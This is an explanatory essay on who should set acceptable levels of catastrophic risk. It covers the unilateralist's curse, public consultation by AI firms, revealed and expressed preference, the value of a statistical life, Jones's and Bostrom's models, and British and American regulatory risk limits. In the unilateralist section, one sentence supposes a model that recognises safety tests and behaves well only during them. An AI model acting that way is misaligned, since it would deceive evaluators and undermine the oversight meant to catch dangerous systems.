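Letting each company decide for itself can be dangerous even without greed or rivalry. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg explain why in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). If several people can each take a step that affects everyone, and each cares only about the common good but acts on their own judgement, the step will happen more often than it should, because the person who most overestimates its value decides for the whole group. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may well have paid too much because everybody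 else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose that five developers are considering a step that is in fact too dangerous, such as publishing a model that anyone can copy and nobody can recall. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one takes the step is:

1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup> = 1 − 0.59 = 41%

With ten developers the chance would be 65%. To bring it back down to 10% with five developers, each would have to reduce its error rate to about 2%.

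But their errors are probably not independent. Developers hire one another's staff, train models in similar ways and use similar tests. If a model can recognize a safety test and behave well during it, the same kind of test could mislead all five. The table compares independent mistakes with two other cases. In one, there is a 5% chance that a shared flaw misleads all five developers, and independent mistakes account for the rest of each developer's 10% chance of error. In the other, all five are always right or wrong together.

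| | At least one wrongly goes ahead | A majority wrongly favours going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | 41% | 0.9% |
| Partly shared errors | 28% | 5% |
| Fully shared errors | 10% | 10% |

When developers' errors are correlated, the curse is weaker, but a vote among developers is also less useful. If their errors are independent, requiring a majority cuts the risk from 41% to under 1%. If their errors are fully shared, consulting the other four companies adds no protection, and only someone with different evidence or methods could catch the mistake. Developers who defend acting alone by saying that everyone in the field agrees with them are therefore giving a good reason for outside review, since that agreement may come from shared errors.

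Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg propose a principle of conformity, which discourages people from acting alone in such situations. They consider having members share their evidence and reasoning, treat the others' disagreement as a sign of their own error, or defer to a group decision such as a majority vote. A rule that lets any one member block the step would block too many safe steps. If each of the five had a 10% chance of wrongly judging a safe step dangerous, at least one would block it 41% of the time.

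The critical essay *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites the 2016 article's concession that the historical record doesn't clearly support the principle of conformity. Many advances came from people whose contemporaries would have stopped them. This is a serious objection to conformity in science or politics, where others can usually correct a dissident's mistake. It is much weaker when a step could kill everyone, because a record of successful mavericks leaves out any society that a maverick destroyed.

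### Whether consulting the public is enough

Some developers have asked the public for advice. In 2023 Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit, to have about 1,000 Americans propose and vote on principles for its chatbot. The same year OpenAI offered ten grants of $100,000 for experiments in "democratic inputs to AI", but said that for now the results would not bind its decisions. Lovely calls Anthropic's exercise "little more than dressed up 'market research'", because the company chose whether and how to use the answers, and asked people how they would adjust the technology, not whether it should exist.

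The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal (2022) reach a similar conclusion in *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*. They accept that companies can strengthen democratic values such as transparency and accountability, but argue that companies currently lack the right kind of authority to make AI governance democratic. People who attend a company's hearings cannot dismiss its board, even if it publishes its risk reports and holds hearings in many countries.

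The Democracy Levels framework, by Aviv Ovadya and colleagues, ranks arrangements by how much power a company or other authority has handed to a democratic process. Advice that the company may ignore ranks low, and a binding decision ranks much higher. Suppose Anthropic asked its 1,000 Americans whether to train a more dangerous model, and 700 said no. If it could still train the model, it would have learned something useful about public opinion, but it would have no more right to proceed than before.

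A binding vote by 1,000 Americans would still leave out nearly everyone at risk. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a citizens' assembly that represents the diversity of humanity and is independent of both the companies and national governments. Such an assembly could plausibly speak for the people exposed if its members had time to hear evidence and could reject the whole project, not just amend it. But a company that gave the assembly a veto could withdraw the veto as soon as it was used, unless a law or contract prevented that.

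## Reading acceptable risk from behaviour and from surveys

No assembly can yet speak for all of humanity, and few electorates have voted on a catastrophic risk. Since the 1960s, some engineers and economists have tried to estimate, without a vote, how much danger the public accepts. One method, revealed preference, infers the answer from what people do or have long tolerated. The other, expressed preference, asks a sample of people in a survey. If either method worked for extinction risk, officials could use it to estimate the public's limit, and it would matter much less who the officials were.

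### Starr's accident records

The best-known attempt to infer acceptable risk from behaviour is *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (Starr, 1969), published in *Science* when Chauncey Starr was dean of engineering at UCLA. Starr assumed that society had reached acceptable balances between the benefits and costs of technology by trial, error and correction. If so, accident statistics already show what risks the public accepts.

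He measured risk as the chance of death per person per hour of exposure, which let him compare activities as different as skiing and flying. If a million people each ski for 20 hours a winter and 20 of them die, the risk is 20 deaths in 20 million hours, or one in a million per hour. He measured benefit in dollars, using what people spent on an activity or what it added to their income. When he plotted risk against benefit, he reported three patterns:

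- The public accepts voluntary risks, such as those of hunting, at roughly 1,000 times the level of involuntary ones, such as those of electric power.
- Acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so people put up with eight times the risk for twice the benefit.
- The death rate from disease seems to act as a psychological yardstick for other risks. As car travel spread, for example, its risk per hour fell and then levelled off close to the risk from disease.

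Starr was writing about ordinary technologies, and his numbers imply a very large expected loss of life when applied to extinction. Just under 1% of Americans die each year, mostly from disease. A thousandth of that, the rough level for an involuntary risk, is 1 in 100,000 a year. A yearly chance of extinction at that level would add up to about 1 in 1,000 over a century, or 8 million expected deaths. The cube rule would permit far more if the benefits were large.

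### What the records leave out

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data. They found that risk rose with the 1.8 power of benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. Doubling the benefit would make 3.5 times the voluntary risk acceptable, but 64 times the involuntary risk. The two curves also cross, so they do not differ by a constant factor of 1,000. The involuntary curve rested on only three activities after they left out natural disasters, which bring no benefit and which Starr had placed arbitrarily on the graph.

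The benefits were just as uncertain. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year per person by estimating how much of the national income depended on it. Otway and Cohen estimated at most $100 from the whole industry's sales. If acceptable risk rises with the cube of the benefit, a tenfold change in the benefit changes the acceptable risk a thousandfold, which is as large as the gap Starr found between voluntary and involuntary risks.

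Starr had also taken the cube rule partly from miners' wages, which rose with the danger of the job. But a miner's wage pays mostly for the work itself. When Otway and Cohen subtracted about $2 an hour for the work, the remaining pay rose roughly in proportion to the risk rather than its cube. Larger coal mines paid more despite having fewer accidents. Otway and Cohen acknowledged that Starr had attached proper warnings to his results, and blamed other people for treating the results as laws of behaviour.

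Better data could have fixed some of these problems, but not the assumption that people approve of whatever risks they have put up with. A miner in a town with one employer may take a dangerous job because the alternative is no job. Smoking in the 1950s didn't show that smokers accepted the risk of lung cancer, because tobacco companies were playing down the evidence. Starr recognised part of this problem, warning that authorities or dogma can influence how much risk the public accepts. To include the Vietnam War in his analysis, he had to assume that society expected some long-range benefit from it. The deaths of conscripts are weak evidence of the risk they were willing to take, because they were compelled to serve.

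The same reasoning would imply that humanity approves of nuclear arsenals, since it has lived with them for about eighty years. But most people at risk from those weapons never had a say in them, and secrecy kept even voters in nuclear-armed states from judging the danger. Starr's starting point, that people reach a balance by trial and error, also fails for extinction because they would have to survive the errors. No accident record could include a society that accepted too large a risk of extinction.

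### Asking people instead

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues tested Starr's conclusions with a survey, published as *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* They asked 76 people from the League of Women Voters, an American civic organization, about 30 activities and technologies, including nuclear power, handguns, surgery, bicycles and food colouring.

Some participants rated the total benefit of each item to society and others rated its total risk of death. They gave the lowest item a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so an item with 20 was twice as beneficial or risky. All of them then judged whether each item was safe enough, or by what factor it should be safer or could be riskier. The researchers explained that an acceptable risk was the level at which more safety would no longer be worth its cost, which did not have to be zero. Finally, they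 rated the risks on nine characteristics, such as whether people took them voluntarily, how well scientists understood them and how much dread they caused.

The participants thought that most current risks were too high, and they saw little connection between an activity's risks and its benefits. Both results count against Starr, because a society that had already found acceptable balances would presumably not look so unsafe to its own members. However, the risk levels that participants called acceptable did rise with benefit, and they were higher for voluntary and familiar risks. The participants agreed with something like Starr's pattern as a standard, but they did not think society had met it.

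The nine characteristics reduced to two dimensions, one mainly about how familiar, voluntary and controllable a risk was, and the other about dread and how deadly an accident would be. Nuclear power was rated badly on both, which helps explain why many people fear it more than cars, although cars kill far more people.

Experts often treat this as a mistake, and Stephen Breyer's proposed corps of civil servants was meant partly to correct it. But dread and unfamiliarity also reflect things that a count of expected deaths leaves out. People may dread a risk because it could kill many people at once, and an unfamiliar technology has no track record to support its safety estimates. Both apply to civilization-scale risks. In a later article, *Acceptable Risk*, Fischhoff argued that a logically defensible regulation has to consider all of a technology's consequences, benefits as well as risks.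 On that view, no risk is acceptable in itself, and a survey that asks only about danger omits the benefits needed to judge whether a risk is acceptable.

People can also feel too little dread about a risk. Someone who uses an AI model every day to write emails may find it familiar and harmless, although the danger that worries researchers would come from a later model that nobody has used.

The study has several weaknesses as a guide to the public's limit. Members of a civic group in one Oregon city do not represent the United States or the world. The result also depended on the researchers' definition of "acceptable", since people who took the word to mean "what I would agree to" might have given much lower levels. Framing also affects answers, as it did in the disease experiment that Dahl cited. If a survey on extinction gives different answers for "a 99% chance that humanity survives"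 and "a 1% chance that everyone dies", whoever chooses the wording influences the limit.

Survey answers are least informative when probabilities are very small. In another study by some of the same researchers, students and League members estimated how often 41 causes of death occur, and they tended to overestimate rare causes and underestimate common ones. Suppose people say they would pay $10 on average to remove a one-in-a-million chance of death. That implies that preventing one death is worth $10 million. If they also say $10 for a one-in-a-billion chance, because both sound like "almost never", the implied value is $10 billion. Limits on extinction risk may well have to lie in this range of very small probabilities. Recent polls about AI have the same problem whenever they ask for a percentage.

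### The price of a statistical life

Governments nevertheless routinely use people's preferences about risk, through the value of a statistical life. Some officials used to value a life by a typical person's lifetime earnings. *Measuring the Monetary Value of Lifesaving Programs* objected that this treats people as the property of the state, or assumes that the purpose of policy is to maximize national output. This method would also assign almost no value to saving retired people.

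The modern figure for the value of a statistical life, which Thornley and Shulman would apply to catastrophes, comes from what people would pay for their own safety. Suppose that drivers are willing to pay $142 on average for a device that cuts their chance of dying by 1 in 100,000. If 100,000 drivers buy it, they pay $14.2 million in total and the devices save one life on average, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. This doesn't put a price on any particular person's life, because no one knows which driver the device will save.

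That is also the official American figure. The US Department of Transportation's web page for its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) gives $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025. The department raises the figure as prices and real incomes rise, and for 2012 it was $9.1 million.

The method gives a sensible answer for a one-in-a-million chance of killing all Americans, of whom there are roughly 340 million:

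1/1,000,000 × 340 million people = 340 expected deaths

340 × $14.2 million = $4.8 billion

The government should be willing to spend up to $4.8 billion to remove this risk, or $14.20 for each American. That is a large sum for a danger that most people would treat as zero. The same multiplication stops making sense as the probability rises.

| Chance of killing all Americans | Value per person | Total value |
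|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | $14.20 | $4.8 billion |
| 1 in 100 | $142,000 | $48 trillion |
| Certain | $14.2 million | $4.8 quadrillion |

The last total is about 160 times what the United States produces in a year, so nobody could pay it. Using the table's values to judge risks would also mean accepting a 1% chance of killing every American in return for anything worth more than $48 trillion, which is less than two years of national output.

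The calculation fails for large risks because it assumes that people would want the same payment for each additional unit of risk. Someone who would accept $14.20 for a one-in-a-million chance of death would not accept $14.2 million to die for certain, since the money would be useless to her. At high probabilities, people would also demand more to accept a risk than they would pay to avoid it, because their wealth limits only what they can pay. Many would refuse any sum. Officials therefore have to choose which amount to use. If people have a right not to be exposed, as Nozick thought, the laboratory should have to offer what they demand. If the laboratory has a right to take the risk, the public has to pay it to stop. For large risks, the method's answer therefore depends on who has the right to decide, so the method can't settle that question.

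The figure also describes what each person would pay to avoid their own death when everyone else survives. Most parents would presumably pay more to prevent an event that would kill their children as well. Because the figure rises with income, officials who applied the method worldwide would assign a lower value to the life of a farmer in Malawi than to that of an engineer in California, although both face the same risk from the same experiment.

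Officials can also stop putting a value on the lives a rule would save. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency said it would no longer put a money value on the deaths and illnesses that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, though it would still estimate the cost to industry. Under the previous administration the agency had estimated up to $77 in health benefits for each dollar spent on reducing fine particles, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA says it will stop calculating healthcare savings* (2026). The agency argued that its earlier figures had given the public "a false sense of precision", and said it still considered people's health. Joseph Goffman, who ran the agency's air office under President Biden, replied that it could have given a range of estimates to show its uncertainty (Hirji, *EPA will no longer consider value of human health benefits*). Estimates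 of extinction risk are much less certain than estimates of deaths from soot, so an agency that followed the new reasoning would leave extinction out of its calculations.

### How much extinction risk would growth justify?

Some economists extend the value of life to gambles with the whole human population. They ask how large a chance of extinction a government should accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, if its only goal were to maximize people's expected well-being. Jones (2023) gives the clearest model in *The A.I. Dilemma*, though he says he is not trying to produce an exact answer.

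Jones supposes that AI makes consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone, a figure he made up. He takes a year of life in the United States to be worth about $250,000, or about six times the average person's yearly consumption of $40,000. Running the AI for another year therefore brings an expected loss worth 6% of a year's consumption and a gain of 10%, so it is worth doing. As people grow richer, a year of life becomes worth more relative to consumption. The government should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

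How soon that happens depends on how quickly people stop caring about extra consumption. If every doubling adds the same amount to their well-being, which economists call log utility, the government should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise 55-fold, and the total chance of extinction would be about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, the government should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the risk has reached 4%. If the yearly chance of extinction is 2% instead of 1%, the government should never start, because the cost is already 12%.

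In a second model, everyone faces the danger once, when AI arrives. The table shows the largest chance of extinction that the government would accept in exchange for each of three benefits.

| | Each doubling of consumption adds nearly the same | Each doubling adds half as much as the last | Each doubling adds a quarter as much as the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of 10% a year | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
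| Infinite consumption at once | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Growth of 10% a year and lives of 200 years instead of 100 | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |

In the last two columns even infinite wealth justifies little risk, because consumption can add only a limited amount of well-being. Longer lives raise the acceptable risk sharply because extinction and ordinary death are both losses of life, and extra years don't lose their value as fast as extra consumption does. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) reaches a similar result with a risk that builds up gradually. When the value of extra consumption falls faster than under log utility, the government tolerates very little extinction risk, however fast the economy grows.

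Economists can study the shape of this curve, for example by observing how people handle gambles with money, and many prefer the last two columns. Jones finds the results of log utility unappealing. But no study of ordinary gambles has observed people with 55 times today's consumption, and other parts of the model are moral choices, such as how much the future should count. In the middle column with infinite consumption, when Jones gives future years more weight, the acceptable risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1% if lives stay the same length, but rises from about 30% to 91% if they become twice as long.

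The model also treats a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, because either way each person has a 10% chance of dying. Jones notes that many people would disagree and might want stricter limits. Tom, who refuses to risk all of humanity, is one of them, and the model gives him no reason to change his mind.

### Bostrom's surgery

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, so he argues that doing nothing is not safe either. He considers only people who are alive now, and his simplest calculation leaves out economic growth and includes only how long they would live.

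He assumes that they have 40 years left to live on average, and that a successful superintelligence would let them live about 1,400 years by keeping everyone's risk of dying as low as a healthy 20-year-old's. Launching it at once gives a longer life expectancy than never launching it if:

(1 − chance of extinction) × 1,400 years > 40 years

This holds for any chance of extinction below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the same calculation would give a limit of 33%.

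These limits fall quickly when the assumptions change. If people value each future year 3% less than the one before, 40 more years are worth about 18 and 1,400 are worth about 33, so the limit drops from 97% to 44%. Bostrom uses 3% as one of his rates. He also grants that few people would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying immediately, and he adds this kind of caution to his later models.

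Those models estimate the best time to launch, which is more useful than comparing launching at once with never launching. Suppose that safety research cuts the risk by 10% of its current level each year. Without discounting, under Bostrom's formula it is best to launch once the risk has fallen to about 19%. At that point, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But each person would have a 2.5% chance of dying that year and missing an 81% chance of a very long life, which is also a loss of about two points. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop the technology quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it fully.

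Bostrom presents this as one way of looking at the problem and says that it doesn't by itself support any policy. In his earlier calculation, which counted future people, even a tiny reduction in existential risk was worth more than a billion lives. His reasoning can therefore support either enormous caution or a 19% gamble, depending on whose lives he counts. Critics still expect people to use the paper as an argument for haste. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and fears that AI will kill him before he reaches 65.

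His reaction also shows that what is good for people according to a model can differ from what they want. On Bostrom's account, older, sicker and poorer people should generally prefer an earlier launch, because they have less to lose and less time to wait. But he acknowledges that an old person may want a delay for the sake of a grandchild, and that some people may want to hurry for profit or glory. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that accepting a risk of a few percent could be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should be willing to take even larger risks. If that is right, the risk that people who run AI companies will accept is a poor guide to how much everyone else would accept.

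Bostrom's comparison with surgery also leaves out the patient's consent. A surgeon who thinks an operation gives the best odds still has to ask, and a patient who prefers her remaining months to a 19% chance of dying on the table may refuse. Superintelligence would expose all 8 billion people to the risk, including those who refuse. Their average life expectancy doesn't settle whether a government may go ahead without asking them, which is one reason some theorists look for a fair procedure instead of a number.

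## Fair procedure and official risk limits

The procedural approach counts a risk as acceptable because people accepted it through a fair procedure, not because it falls below a numerical limit. Much of the case for it comes from *Acceptable Risk* (1981), by Baruch Fischhoff, Sarah Lichtenstein, Paul Slovic, Stephen Derby and Ralph Keeney. It grew out of a study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors and wanted to know how safe they should be. The book concludes that no method could answer that question without value judgements.

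### Accepting options rather than risks

*Acceptable Risk*, by Baruch Fischhoff and his colleagues, compares three ways to find an acceptable level of risk. Officials can rely on professionals such as engineers, who have to decide how much a client should pay for extra safety. They can infer a limit from risks that people have tolerated, as Chauncey Starr did, but this assumes that those risks were acceptable. Or they can add up costs and benefits in a formal analysis, where the analyst chooses which consequences to count, and whose. Fischhoff and his colleagues thought that people who look for an objective method may stop noticing the values they are putting into it.

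They also argued that people accept options, not risks. Ines voted for an experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing everyone because it would lead to valuable medicines. Suppose a colleague finds that a safer virus would yield the same medicines for an extra $5 million, with a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone. Expected deaths would fall from 8,000 to 8. Ines would surely switch, because she would no longer have a reason to accept the first experiment, even though it is as dangerous as before.

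If the law allowed any experiment with a risk below one in 100,000, the laboratory could use the more dangerous virus, save the $5 million and still comply. Whoever draws up the list of options also has a good deal of influence, because a laboratory can exclude the safer virus by offering a choice only between its own experiment and no medicines at all.

### Trust, liability and consent

The US National Academy of Sciences treated estimating a risk and evaluating it as two separate stages. Rayner and Cantor (1987), in *How Fair Is Safe Enough?*, rejected this separation and argued that a risk to society depends on relations between people as much as on probability. According to a related paper, *Fairness hypothesis and managing the risks of societal technology choices*, a society whose members want different amounts of safety cannot agree on a single safe level. It is more useful to ask whether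 they can agree on how the people affected give their consent, who pays if something goes wrong, and why anyone should trust the institutions in charge.

People can disagree about each of these. An electricity company may treat its customers' purchases as consent to a reactor, while the regulator thinks a lawful licence is enough and the neighbours want to be asked. Rayner and Cantor tested their idea only in a pilot study on new nuclear technologies, so the evidence is thin, but the idea helps explain why people who agree about the size of a risk can still fight over it.

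Nobody can be compensated for extinction, and it is impossible to get everyone's consent to the risk, so a fair decision has to depend mostly on trust, which no track record yet supports.

### When a fair procedure approves a disaster

Suppose a citizens' assembly representing all of humanity hears both sides for six months and votes by 85% to allow a pathogen experiment. Its advisers put the risk at one in a billion, but they have overlooked a flaw and the true risk is one in a hundred. The vote was fair, but it does not reduce the risk of the experiment.

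John Rawls distinguished procedures that make a result fair from procedures that merely aim at the right result. If people place fair bets, the resulting division of the money is fair. In a criminal trial, the defendant is guilty or innocent whatever the jury decides. Estimating a risk is like a trial, because the assembly can get it wrong. Deciding how much risk to accept is more like the bets, but the comparison is imperfect. If the assembly knew that the risk was one in a hundred and approved the experiment to make cheaper cosmetics, most people would think it had decided badly, and children who had no vote could fairly complain.

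A defender of procedure can answer that expert panels also overlook flaws, and that an assembly required to hear dissent may be more likely to find them. A fair procedure can also include a limit on what it may approve, much as a constitution stops a majority from voting away basic rights. People could agree on that limit before anyone has invested money in a particular experiment. Some safety regulators have set similar limits for ordinary hazards.

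### Britain's three bands

In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the public inquiry into the planned Sizewell B nuclear reactor, asked Britain's safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), to publish guidelines on tolerable risk. He wrote that "the opinion of the public should underlie the evaluation of risk". Many experts had thought the subject too difficult for the public, or feared that discussing it would only provoke objections. HSE's reply, *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988), argued that the people who bear the risk, and not experts alone, should make the final judgements, with the best technical advice.

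HSE distinguishes a tolerable risk from an acceptable one. People tolerate a risk when they live with it for some benefit, trust that someone is controlling it and want it reduced further where possible. They accept a risk when they are content to leave it roughly as it is. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001) applies the distinction to hazards in general and divides a person's yearly chance of death into three bands.

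- **Unacceptable:** above 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, or 1 in 1,000 for a worker. HSE rules out the activity whatever its benefits, unless there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- **Tolerable:** between that limit and 1 in a million. The operator must reduce the risk as far as is reasonably practicable.
- **Broadly acceptable:** below 1 in a million. HSE does not usually ask for more, though operators must still take any reasonably practicable precaution.

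Deciding what is "reasonably practicable" takes most of the judgement. Suppose a factory exposes each of 1,000 neighbours to a 1 in 100,000 yearly risk of death, and a new valve would halve that risk for 20 years. The valve would prevent 0.1 deaths on average. At HSE's 2001 value of £1 million for preventing a death, the benefit is £100,000. HSE allows the comparison to favour safety, so the factory could have to pay £150,000 for the valve, but probably not £5 million. Someone has to decide at what point between those sums the cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE also uses higher values for risks that people particularly dread.

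The top band protects each person regardless of how much other people would gain, while the middle band allows the kind of trade-off Ines favours. HSE combined the two approaches because it found each inadequate alone. A rule based only on costs and benefits would set no upper limit on risk, and one based only on individual rights could force regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases.

It is less clear that the numbers express the public's opinion. A working group of officials and outside experts, including the chairman of an industrial gas company, produced the nuclear document. According to Hansard (1988), the record of Parliament, 24 organizations and individuals sent comments. A second public inquiry, into a reactor at Hinkley Point, examined the document, and HSE revised it in 1992. Parliament created the legal framework but left the numbers to HSE, which calls them guidelines,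 although the engineers' *Model Code for the Management of Risk Issues* states that elected representatives in Parliament define the British public's attitude to major hazards. Twenty-four comments gave the numbers little public mandate, but objectors could challenge them at a public inquiry, and ministers could intervene.

Elected politicians have sometimes asked for stricter safety regulation than the size of the risk would suggest. After four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993, ministers asked for proposals to license companies that run adventure activities. HSE acknowledged that the risk of death had been low and that licensing was normally for hazards such as explosives and nuclear plants. But licensing had support in the public consultation and became law in 1996.

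### American limits for aircraft and reactors

The US Federal Aviation Administration sets a much smaller number. As Koessler and colleagues report, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The figure comes from accident records and a convenient assumption. Large aircraft had suffered about one serious accident per million flight-hours, and about a tenth of those came from failures of the aircraft's own systems. Officials assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible failures that could bring it down, and shared the allowance among them:

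1/1,000,000 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 1/1,000,000,000

The standard therefore required new aircraft to be at least as safe as existing ones. It is also possible to check whether they meet it, because airliners fly tens of millions of hours a year, and a kind of failure that happened a hundred times too often would soon cause several accidents.

The U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took seven years after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor to settle its safety goals. A presidential commission on the accident told the agency to explain how safe it wanted reactors to be. The NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy* describes who influenced the goals.

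The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of experts that reviews reactor safety for the NRC, made the first formal proposal in 1980, with limits on the risk to each neighbour and on total deaths. It based the limit for total cancer deaths on a comparison with coal. Pollution from a coal plant killed an estimated 10 to 200 people for every 10 billion kilowatt-hours, so the committee would allow a reactor at most 10 deaths and aim for fewer than two. It also gave large accidents extra weight by raising the number of early deaths to the power of 1.2, so 1,000 early deaths in one accident would count as about 4,000.

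Industry groups made counter-proposals. The Atomic Industrial Forum suggested a yearly limit of 1 in 100,000 for the person most at risk, and thought companies should spend $100 to prevent each unit of radiation dose to the public. The NRC later proposed $1,000. Starr, by then at the electricity industry's research institute, argued that plant owners would often want more safety than the public demanded, to protect their investment. Universities and public interest groups joined the industry at two workshops in 1981. The NRC published a draft policy in 1982, took public comments, tried out a revised version from 1983 and issued the final policy in August 1986. The NRC's new chairman, Lando Zech, signed it, and three other commissioners agreed, two of them adding views of their own.

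The final policy has two general goals. Individuals should bear no significant additional risk from nuclear plants, and the risk to society should be no greater than, or comparable to, that of other ways to generate electricity. Two numerical objectives support them:

- For an average person within a mile of a plant, the risk of a prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of such a death from all other accidents.
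- For people within ten miles, the risk of fatal cancer from the plant should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

Other accidents kill about 5 in 10,000 Americans a year and cancer about 2 in 1,000, so these objectives come to about 1 in 2 million and 1 in 500,000 a year.

The 1983 version considered cancer within fifty miles and included a limit on core meltdowns and a rule for weighing costs against benefits. The commissioners dropped the limit and the rule from the final objectives and did not adopt the advisory committee's extra weight for large accidents. The committee pointed out that the cancer objective limits the risk to individuals, regardless of how many people a plant endangers. A reactor near a million people can meet the same figure as a reactor near a thousand.

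Travers (2001), in *Modified Reactor Safety Goal Policy Statement*, notes that the NRC's safety goal policy was not a regulation, although it influenced later ones. Congress had asked for "adequate protection" of the public and left the NRC to decide what that meant. Elected politicians therefore chose the people who set the limit, but did not vote on it. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, report that the United States aims to keep the chance of serious damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 a year, and that France's limit is ten times lower.

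### Extending a British limit to extinction

Regulators wrote all these limits for accidents that most people would survive. In 2001 HSE also proposed a criterion for large accidents, which treats an accident that kills 50 people at an industrial site as intolerable if its chance is more than 1 in 5,000 a year. That allows 0.01 expected deaths a year. Extinction would kill 160 million times as many people, so if tolerance falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for extinction is:

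5,000 × 160,000,000 = 800,000,000,000, or 1 in 800 billion a year

Some regulators reduce their tolerance faster than this. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites have lowered the tolerated probability with the square of the number of deaths, so an accident with ten times as many deaths has to be a hundred times less likely. The table shows what these rules imply for extinction, alongside the British limits for individuals and a version of the American 0.1% rule. The row for the American rule assumes a natural extinction risk of 1 in a million a year, since a typical mammal species lasts about a million years.

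| Rule | Yearly chance of extinction | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for an individual | 1 in 10,000 | 800,000 |
| British "broadly acceptable" level for an individual | 1 in 1 million | 8,000 |
| 0.1% of natural extinction risk | 1 in 1 billion | 8 |
| 50-death criterion, in proportion | 1 in 800 billion | 0.01 |
| 50-death criterion, with the American committee's power of 1.2 | 1 in 35 trillion | 0.0002 |
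| 50-death criterion, with the square | 1 in 128 quintillion | less than a billionth |

The British limits on individual risk allow a much higher risk to all of humanity than the British criterion for large accidents does, because they do not reflect how many people die together. Even the "broadly acceptable" level for individuals, 1 in a million a year, is 800,000 times too high by the criterion for large accidents. Anyone who quotes "one in a million" as the accepted standard for a risk to all of humanity is using a number that regulators chose for a different problem.

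The calculation does not show that the British public accepts a 1 in 800 billion chance of extinction. HSE proposed its criterion with industrial sites in mind, and a judgement about 50 deaths is weak evidence of what people think about 8 billion. The calculation also leaves out future generations, which would make the limit stricter, and the activity's benefits, which might make it looser. HSE itself believes that society rejects some risks because the consequences are too extreme, however unlikely, and someone who holds that view about extinction would not want a numerical limit at all.

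The limit would also be nearly impossible to apply. A yearly chance of 1 in 800 billion means one event every 800 billion years on average, or about 58 times the age of the universe. An asteroid as large as the one that killed the dinosaurs hits the Earth about once in 100 million years, which is 8,000 times as often. No laboratory could show that its risk was so low, because the chance of a mistake in its safety analysis would be far greater. The limit would in effect ban any activity with a conceivable path to extinction if laboratories had to prove that they met it, but would stop almost nothing if opponents had to prove that a laboratory exceeded it. Whoever assigned the burden of proof would therefore have more influence than whoever chose the number.

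### Experts estimate, representatives decide

Having experts estimate a risk and elected representatives decide how much of it to accept seems to give each group the question it is best placed to answer. The NRC's advisory committee described setting the limits as a mainly social and political task, but then proposed a full set of limits itself. This did little harm to the division of labour, because the commissioners could reject the committee's numbers and rejected several. Choices about how to handle uncertainty are more of a problem, because they are easy to mistake for part of the science.

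British limits on workplace chemicals came from an arrangement of this kind. HSE explains that one group considered the scientific evidence, while a separate committee weighed the danger to health against the cost of reducing exposure. Where a chemical seemed to have a safe level, the scientific group recommended the limit. If rats showed no harm at 100 units, for example, the group might divide by 10 in case people are more sensitive than rats, and by 10 again because the data are poor, giving a limit of 1 unit. Dividing by 3 each time would give a limit of about 11 units. The studies don't show which number to use, and a group that chooses 3 over 10 accepts more risk on the workers' behalf. HSE put employers' and employees' representatives on both bodies and consulted the public afterwards, so others could at least challenge the choice.

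Experts also decide how to turn their disagreements into one number. Suppose that nine out of ten equally credible models put the yearly chance of a laboratory disaster at 1 in 10 million, and the tenth puts it at 1 in 10,000. If the limit is 1 in a million, the laboratory passes on the median estimate, which is 1 in 10 million. The average is:

0.9 × 1/10,000,000 + 0.1 × 1/10,000 = about 1 in 100,000

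Judged by the average estimate, the laboratory exceeds the limit tenfold. If a legislature set the limit without specifying which kind of estimate to use, it would leave the decision to the statistician. The NRC recognized this problem and chose the average, while also asking its staff to describe the uncertainty.

The risks experts leave out can matter even more. The NRC's 1983 goals did not cover sabotage or the theft of nuclear material because the agency saw no basis for measuring those risks, though it said it would do everything necessary to keep them very low. Deliberate misuse may be the largest danger from an engineered virus, so an estimate that omits it could look reassuringly small.

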